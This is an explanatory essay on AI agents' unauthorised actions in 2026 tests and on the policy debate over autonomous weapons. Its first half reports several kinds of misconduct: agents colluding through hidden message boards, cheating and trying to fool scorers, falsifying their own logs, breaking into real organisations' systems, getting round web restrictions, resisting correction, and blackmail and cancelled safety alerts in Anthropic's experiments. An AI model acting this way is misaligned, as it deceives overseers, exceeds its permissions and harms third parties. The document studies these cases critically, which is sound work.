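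The evidence doesn't yet show whether good judgement will follow from progress on tasks that a computer can check, or whether AI research will keep accelerating once AI does most of it. Someone who thinks judgement is a separate and harder problem can accept every measurement here and still expect AGI to take decades. Unredacted figures on open-ended work, published regularly by several labs, would do more to settle this than another set of problems with known answers.

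## What the unauthorised actions of AI agents show

In July 2026 OpenAI inadvertently learned that some of its agents would attack another company when they could finish a task only by breaking the rules. It had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking ability that included some impossible tasks, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Nobody had told them to, and as far as anyone can tell, they were not hostile to the company.

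Software without feelings or malice can therefore act against its developers' intentions. People still disagree about how much this incident and the others in 2026 show about the danger of more capable systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Two detailed accounts of the attack on it appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined the agents' conduct for METR. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication.

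In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. In some tasks the weakness can't be used that way. OpenAI later counted 198 tasks out of 898 that no model had solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But on 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages in a shared store of software, and other agents soon found the messages. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, took on coordinating roles and passed their notes to successors when their time was running out.

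Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject anything obtained by cheating. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not running any such check.

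More than 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined in. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, and copied four private collections of code and some private data. Many of the agents stopped running on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

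OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues judged that most were trying to understand the scorer. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60% seemed to focus mainly on the scorer and about 30% on solutions or other agents' attempts, though many had both aims.

In either case the agents were trying to pass the test. But METR's version is more worrying for anyone who relies on automated checks, because an agent that can fool a scorer can make its other results untrustworthy too. About 7% of the agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, although the investigators found only small trials of the method.

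### What the agents wrote before they acted

These models write out their reasoning before they act, so the investigators could read it. Many of the agents had noted that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that attacking external infrastructure was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher asking for access to data, because it considered the plan manipulative, and the agent that had suggested the email dropped the idea. But such objections rarely made much difference. No agent in the records alerted a human, and only three to six considered doing so.

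Some of the Hugging Face agents recognised that they were doing wrong and carried on. This shows that the ability to reason well about morality, which had reassured Marc Andreessen about language models, isn't enough to keep them from doing wrong.

The agents also don't look much like conspirators against humanity. They often planned how to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found very little reasoning about how to deceive people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was finding out, fairly cautiously, what it could do.

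These conclusions about motives are less certain than the counts of messages and agents. There were about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long. That was too much for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what determined its behaviour.

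### How training encouraged the cheating

OpenAI's explanation begins with reward hacking, in which a system earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. An OpenAI boat-racing program had done this years earlier, getting a high score by crashing. The new systems had more ways to cheat. During training, OpenAI asked one agent to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the computer and changed the time on it. The agent received its reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

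OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. Agents had also learned to leave each other messages through improvised channels. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Customers will pay for these qualities, but here they made the cheating worse. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work.

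Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, suggested in a September essay that the automatic scorers had been rewarding cheating they failed to detect. Financiarul's Romanian report *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes the essay. The training example in OpenAI's account supports his suggestion.

Andreessen had said that AI has only what people design into it, but nobody at OpenAI wanted this habit.

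People also made ordinary mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. Agents had been using a message board since May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents caused so much traffic that the shared software store failed. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its tests on 7 July, the day before the next message board appeared.

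### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor. Claude was supposed to break into a fictional company, and it mistook the real companies it came across for part of the exercise.

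Three versions of Claude were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful piece of software, which ran on 15 real computers. It had written that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that the internet it saw was fake.
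- An unreleased test model broke into one company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That is reasonable for the test model, which stopped when it learned the truth, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued even after learning it. Anthropic hoped that newer models behave better, but admitted that three isolated cases can't establish a trend.

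Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that carried out a million similar runs would expect about 43 break-ins. The search was also incomplete. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case on 10 September.

### Ten runs in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, recorded a much higher rate of unauthorised action in late July. In 10 of its 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to figures quoted by Cyber Daily. AISI counted 19 such actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

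According to the technical report that Willison (2026) quoted, the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI had not expected anything so serious and saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours".

The test conditions partly explain why AISI's rate differs from Anthropic's. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute gave the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out the most they could do. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The 8% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often an ordinary customer's agent will misbehave.

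In October, however, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had invented false identities to press a real software developer into accepting malicious code, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people was not enough.

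This is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe involves systems that deceive people and resist correction, and Mythos 5 did a little of both, although only to finish a task AISI had given it. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to do either.

### Incidents outside hacking tests

Several cases involved more ordinary work than hacking, so they are less open to the fair objection that a system trained and told to hack will hack. The table draws on Financiarul and the Associated Press.

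| When | What the agent was supposed to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June, OpenAI | Complete a task that required a purchase | Paid from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, after reasoning that the money was probably abandoned |
| June, OpenAI | Look for public information | Entered an organisation's internal system, copied 147,451 rows of private data and did not tell its evaluators |
| June, OpenAI | Complete a task for which it sought data on hospital beds | Got round a block on a government website and took 24 years of data without permission |
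| July, Anthropic | Make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out | Sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which was marked as spam |
| October, OpenAI | Check the results of an evaluation | Tried to upload fraudulent reports of the results |

None of these actions did much damage that we know of, but they show that agents also ignore limits outside hacking exercises. The agents were mostly trying to finish their tasks, except in the case of the false tip, which looks more like carelessness.

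Nobody outside the labs knows how common such incidents are. OpenAI's public list included 19 in mid-October. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reported that the state accuses OpenAI of losing control of its agents at least 80 times. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says every large developer faces these risks. The court has not yet ruled.

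Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number is alarming only if most of the incidents were serious. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how many times the companies had run their agents.

### An experiment with blackmail

Accidents are hard to learn from because nobody has controlled the conditions. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, in which researchers placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm. Each model managed the firm's email and had a goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had a different goal, and that the executive was having an affair.

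The researchers ran the main scenario 100 times for each model. Although nobody had suggested blackmail to the models, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

In a related scenario, the models could leak the firm's secrets to a competitor. When the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, no model leaked them. This is good evidence that the conflict or the threat had caused the leaks. Direct instructions not to harm people or exploit their private affairs reduced but did not eliminate blackmail. For Claude Opus 4, the rate fell from 96% to 37%.

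The researchers also built a scenario in which the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. This is the closest the evidence comes to a killer robot, but the scenario was fictional and took place entirely in text.

Critics called the scenarios contrived, and the researchers largely agreed. They had left the models few options other than failure or harm, and had placed the evidence of the affair beside the news of the replacement. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might just be continuing a familiar plot. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on scheming AI risked repeating the mistakes of the 1970s, when scientists read too much into anecdotes about apes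 using sign language.

One finding may support the critics or undermine them. In a version of the experiment where Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. One might expect the reverse if the model had only been acting out a story. But a model's statement about what it believes is weak evidence of what it would do in a real office.

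Part of this criticism no longer holds after the incidents of 2026, when OpenAI accidentally trapped its agents between failure and wrongdoing many times by giving them impossible tasks. In 2025 it was still fair to say that no sensible company would do this. The incidents provide no comparable support for the blackmail results, because the agents were trying to pass tests and no executive was threatening to replace them.

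### The case for an engineering failure

Andrew Ng, who once compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, regards the Hugging Face break-in as an engineering failure, not a sign of existential danger. Much supports this view, because engineers know how to fix all the mistakes involved. OpenAI set impossible tasks, switched off safeguards, failed to isolate its agents and missed the warnings. Anthropic connected a supposed simulation to the real internet.

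Some early evidence suggests the fixes work. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI called this result preliminary, and nobody outside the company has reported checking it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, and Jerry Kaplan have also cautioned against reading too much into the incidents. But the incidents are good reason to worry about cybersecurity and product liability, the more immediate problems that Kaplan wants people to focus on.

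Still, an engineering failure can be serious, and the label does not explain what failed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that OpenAI itself concluded the break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Better isolation would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but they would still have been trying to cheat. That matters because each new model is likely to be better at finding gaps in its isolation.

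### Early forms of what people had predicted

People who expect a catastrophe see these incidents as the first signs of instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to produce the same intermediate aims. The agents at Hugging Face had different tasks, but they all looked for more access because it would help with nearly any task. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR classified, 66 expressed a general interest in shared infrastructure or login details. Nobody had built in a desire for access, and Pinker's theory that dominance comes from evolution does not explain why the agents sought it.

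The aim also outlasted individual agents. New agents read the notes on the message board, adopted the project and continued it for days. The board partly made up for how much language models forget between conversations, which before 2026 made it reasonable to doubt that they could keep up a long project against their owners' wishes. On 19 July agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left and used them to regain control of part of OpenAI's system.

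The evidence on survival fits the theory less well. Many agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, because the results would help the others. Some did this only after deciding that they had already lost their chance of passing, and others needed persuading. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who had allowed that a program with many copies needn't protect any particular one, but it differs from most people's idea of a machine that refuses to be switched off. A group whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared goal could also be harder to stop than a single machine that protects only itself.

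Nobody has observed a system seeking power for longer than its task required, or trying to kill a real person. The agents stole access and data to pass tests or finish errands. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some waited for it to come back or reported the loss to the other agents. This does not show that they would have been harmless with more at stake, and METR's investigation did not examine whether they would have gone further in other circumstances.

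### Evidence that would help to decide

If Ng is right, unauthorised actions should largely disappear when companies give their agents achievable tasks, state clearly what is forbidden and isolate the agents properly. They should also remain rare as models become more capable. A year of published results from several labs showing this, with the number of runs as well as incidents, would be strong evidence for his view.

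His view would look much weaker if well-run tests kept producing agents that persist with an attack after being told that they are dealing with real people, as Mythos 5 reportedly did. It would look weaker still if agents kept gathering access they no longer needed. Financiarul describes what may be a small example of this. An OpenAI agent that knew it was forbidden to use the web found a way round the restriction, and it kept improving its method after it had found another way to answer and even after it had finished the task. This single case could be a leftover habit from training, but the same behaviour in many unrelated tasks would be much harder to dismiss.

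Researchers also need to know whether further training stops agents from cheating or only from writing about it. Finding out requires access to the models and their training. The Decoder reported that METR has asked for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the proposed remedies address the cause.

In November OpenAI agreed to let METR, Apollo Research and two other groups study its internal models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs that models hide bad behaviour or evade safeguards. But according to Inc. Russia, Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material, so the company will have some control over which questions the researchers can answer.

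## Autonomous weapons that already exist

Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which ignored the limits of their task, an autonomous weapon can kill people while doing exactly what its operator wants. Armed forces have used simple versions since about 1980, so killer robots already exist if the term means weapons that pick their own targets. People dispute how much today's weapons decide for themselves and whether anyone should allow it.

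### From finding a target to attacking it

In an attack, a person or machine has to detect an object, identify it, choose it as a target, decide to fire and guide the weapon to the target. Machines have long done some of these steps. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers itself after a pilot has chosen the target.

Soldiers classify these weapons by how much control a human has over an attack. With a human "in the loop", the machine proposes a target and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it attacks unless somebody vetoes the attack in time. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene after launch, perhaps because the weapon has no radio link.

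A human in the loop is a weaker safeguard when that person has little time and sees only what the machine shows. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had misidentified the plane as an incoming missile, and the soldiers, who had about a minute to decide, accepted that identification.

### Where the official definitions draw the line

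The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator is watching and could stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. It also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before the Pentagon develops and fields them. It doesn't ban such weapons or require a human to approve every shot, though people often assume it does.

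The definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, focuses more on what the user knows. Under this definition, a person activates an autonomous weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The user doesn't choose the particular target or know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

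| Weapon | Autonomous under the US directive? | Autonomous under the ICRC's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that a pilot steers by video all the way to the target | No | No |
| Drone that steers itself to a tank its operator has marked | No, semi-autonomous | No, because the user chose the tank |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself | Yes, under supervision | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area for any enemy radar | Yes | Yes |
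| Landmine | The directive does not cover mines | Yes, in a rudimentary form |

The two definitions agree on most modern weapons, but many governments accept neither. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed meaning a critical gap while the Pentagon is pushing to put AI into weapons. A government that wants no limits on its weapons can also promise to ban "fully autonomous" weapons and define the term so narrowly that no weapon qualifies.

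American policy is moving towards more autonomy. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the Pentagon approved guidance on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it. The guidance describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

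A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". This is hard to reconcile with the automatic guns on American warships, unless he meant only newer kinds of software.

In June President Trump told the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Edwards reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026). Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. Senator Mark Kelly tried to set one limit in law instead. His amendment to the yearly defence bill would keep humans in charge of lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

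### Weapons that have been in service for decades

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy began installing on its ships in 1980. When sailors switch it to automatic, it searches for fast objects heading for the ship, works out which are threats and shoots at those. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers the last ten kilometres in about 14 seconds, so a gun that needed a person to approve each shot might fire too late.

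Few people object to the Phalanx. It fires mainly at missiles, usually over open water, and sailors can turn it off.

The Harpy, which an Israeli company developed in the 1980s, is closer to what critics fear. It is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. Its operators send it to an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles until it picks up a radar signal of the right kind, then dives into the source. Nobody chooses the individual radar, and the Harpy can't detect whether the radar is next to a hospital, so its operators have to consider that before they launch it.

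Makers and users have described both weapons openly for decades, so there is little doubt about what the weapons do. Neither relies on anything like a modern language model. The Harpy needs only a receiver, a list of signals and an autopilot.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on the civil war in Libya. A year earlier, the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli had driven back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small quadcopter that carries explosives. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

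Newspapers around the world announced that a robot had autonomously killed a person for the first time, but the panel had not claimed that. It did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed, and it published no evidence that a particular drone had chosen its own target. Such evidence would have been hard to get from the battlefield, because a drone leaves much the same wreckage whether it finds a truck by itself or a person flies it into one.

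STM's own statements don't settle the question. The company had advertised the Kargu-2's ability to attack autonomously, but after the headlines its chief executive said the drone can't attack unless an operator presses a button. A company has a reason to exaggerate autonomy when looking for customers and to play it down when journalists ask about war crimes. The drone probably could attack without a radio link, but nobody has shown publicly that it killed anyone that way.

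### Drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots. The signal is often weakest just before impact, when the drone is flying low and is near the enemy's jammers. Engineers therefore added software for the last stage of the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video screen, and the software tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone towards it even if the connection fails.

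Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. But these are wartime estimates, not results of a controlled trial, and developers who want orders have a reason to quote the best numbers.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report, attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to drones. That figure covers all drones, and people steer most of them. Even the campaigners who want a ban say that armies have used drones that can strike independently in a few cases, but not widely, according to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

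A drone that follows a marked tank is not an autonomous weapon under either definition, because a person picked the tank. But some manufacturers say their software can also recognise tanks and trucks without human help. An army might need only to let the software mark the target to make a drone with this software an autonomous weapon, and no inspector could see that change from outside.

Both armies can also avoid jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a long optical fibre. Nobody can jam the fibre, so the pilot keeps control until the end. But the fibre limits the drone's range, and each drone still needs a pilot. An army that wants to launch thousands at once therefore has a reason to prefer autonomy even when its connections work.

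### Why slow progress towards AGI is no comfort here

These weapons work without general intelligence. A drone that hunts vehicles needs a camera, a cheap chip and software that recognises shapes, all of which exist. An investor who says that AGI is fifty years away may be right, but that does not address concerns about autonomous weapons. Andreessen's argument that software has no motive to kill does not address them either, because the people who launch the weapons have the motive.

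But these weapons are weak evidence for the extinction argument, which is about AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. If a Harpy drone finds no radar to attack, it runs out of fuel, and somebody has to build, load and launch the next one. Armies could kill enormous numbers of people with such weapons without losing control of any of them.

Autonomous weapons could be connected to the risk of AI escaping human control in two ways. A misaligned system that was good at hacking might take over a network of armed drones, which would give it a physical means of killing people that software alone lacks. Military rivalry could also push governments to rush AI into service before testing it properly. Both concerns are reasonable, but each needs its own evidence, such as evidence of how well armies protect their drone networks. News coverage tends to leave this evidence out. The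 Associated Press report in Mint, for example, went from the failure of talks about weapons to experts' warnings that AI might escape human control.

### The startups Andreessen found

Andreessen joked about finding a killer-robot startup, according to Optimizely. Within a few years, his firm was investing in companies that sell autonomous machines to armed forces.

In 2017 a16z led an early funding round for Shield AI, whose software flies aircraft without a pilot or satellite navigation. Its first product was an unarmed quadcopter that searched buildings ahead of soldiers. In 2024 a16z led a $175 million round for Saronic, which makes unmanned boats for navies. Anduril, a weapons company, is the best match for the joke. Palmer Luckey, who had created the Oculus virtual reality headset, founded it with several partners in 2017, and a16z led its $200 million round in 2020.

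Anduril's explosive drones include the Bolt-M, which is small enough for a soldier to carry. According to the company, the operator draws a box around a target on a screen and chooses the angle of attack, and the drone can then carry out the strike even if it loses its connection. Many Ukrainian drones work this way, and it would make the Bolt-M semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive.

Andreessen has funded Anduril, which makes robots that kill, though the company says a person still chooses whom or what they attack. Outsiders can't easily check this, or how much of the choice a customer could hand over to the software. Laughing at *The Terminator* while investing in Anduril isn't hypocritical, because the joke was about frightening machines with minds of their own. But a16z now makes money when governments buy these weapons, so its partners have a financial interest in the debate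 about regulating them.

### The case for building them

Andreessen has argued that AI will make war less deadly. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that wartime leaders make terrible decisions under pressure and with little information, and that AI advisers would help them avoid needless bloodshed. His argument is for AI advisers, not weapons that choose their own targets, but others have defended such weapons on similar grounds. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine might follow the laws of war better than a soldier, because it feels no fear or desire for revenge and doesn't have to shoot first to save itself.

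Luckey compares autonomous weapons with the crude ones that armies already use. He points out that a landmine can't tell a school bus from a tank, so he sees nothing moral about refusing to build a weapon that can. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that less intelligent weapons are always safer, but it works less well if the autonomous weapon replaces a soldier who could already tell the difference.

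A drone with good aim can also hit the wrong target if its software misidentifies what it sees. Suppose the software recognises 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. On a road with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian cars, it would pick out about 10 tanks and 10 cars. About half of its strikes would hit civilians, even if every drone flew exactly where the software sent it. The same software would do very well in a desert with no civilian traffic, so a claim about precision means little unless it specifies where the army will use the weapon.

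According to the deterrence argument, a country that can't afford as many tanks or ships as its enemy may be able to afford thousands of drones, which would make the enemy hesitate to invade. Ukraine had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia but held back its larger army partly with cheap drones. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) lists a headline about a former Ukrainian defence minister who has launched a "Manhattan Project" for killer robots.

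Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made a similar argument when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. He said that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread "low-cost, high-precision strike", and that America needed quality and quantity. His point is hard to dismiss, because a country that gives up these weapons alone does not stop its enemies from building them. But other governments give the same reason for building theirs. Cheap drones can help an invader as well as a defender, so they will not always make war less likely.

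### The case against them

A court can convict a soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian. But if an autonomous weapon targets a civilian by mistake, it is possible that nobody would be guilty of a war crime, because war crimes usually require intent or something close to it. The commander may not have foreseen the mistake, the programmer may have worked years earlier for another purpose, and the weapon itself can't be tried.

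Defenders of the weapons reply that a commander who sends an unreliable weapon into a crowded town is responsible for what follows. This argument covers reckless use, but it is less helpful when a weapon passes its tests and then fails in a way nobody predicted. That is why the ICRC stresses that autonomous weapons are less predictable than a bullet.

Critics also fear that a war could start or grow without anyone choosing it. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% during the day, mostly within a few minutes, as trading programs reacted to one another. Prices then recovered most of the loss. Stock exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but if two countries' armed drones began reacting to each other over a disputed border, nobody would have the authority to stop both sides, and the deaths could not be reversed. Armies can reduce this danger by requiring a human decision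 before the first shot, though they would lose some of the speed they wanted.

The worry most specific to autonomy is the scale of attack it allows. When each drone needs a pilot, flying 10,000 drones at once takes 10,000 trained people, any of whom might refuse to attack a village. If the drones cost $1,000 each and fly themselves, the same attack costs $10 million, less than the price of three modern Patriot interceptor missiles. The July 2015 letter warned that such weapons would reach terrorists and warlords for this reason. An attacker would still have to get the explosives, move the drones into range and launch them without getting caught, and defenders are developing cheap drones to shoot them down. But these obstacles are smaller for a militia that controls territory than for a lone murderer.

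### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude on secret networks, and early in 2026 it demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label that also threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued. By 1 October an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to a C4ISRNET headline.

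Dario Amodei objected that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He did not oppose autonomous weapons on principle. He called the partly autonomous ones used in Ukraine vital for defending democracies, and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove necessary too. His objection counts against the view that AI companies issue warnings only to advertise their products, because he was telling a large customer that his product wasn't good enough for this use.

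OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of the order and said it had kept a similar limit. The published wording bars using its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than it first appears, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve each attack and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

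The dispute matters less for weapons already in use, because a drone that chases tanks doesn't need a language model like Claude. Language models would be more useful for reading intelligence reports and proposing targets to commanders. In June the Pentagon said it was building a network of AI agents to give commanders faster access to information, and that humans would still make every targeting decision.

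### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026.

Opposition from Russia and the United States had made that unlikely by September, as Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). The members held their five-yearly review conference in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that they begin negotiating a treaty. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without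 Binding Agreement*.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France suggested a document with both binding and optional parts.

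The conference ended on 21 November. Its members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision doesn't require the instrument to be legally binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts may recommend such a treaty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. Such rules could leave the Phalanx in service, so navies should find them easier to accept than a ban on all autonomy.

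In 1995, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because the strongest armies expect to gain a lot from them, and because inspectors would have to examine software as well as count weapons.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention. The UN General Assembly can decide by majority vote, and in October 163 states backed a resolution in one of its committees calling for talks on an agreement. Governments took a similar route with landmines in the 1990s, agreeing on a ban in 1997 after talks under the convention produced only limited rules. Many countries destroyed their stocks as a result of that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states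 decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.
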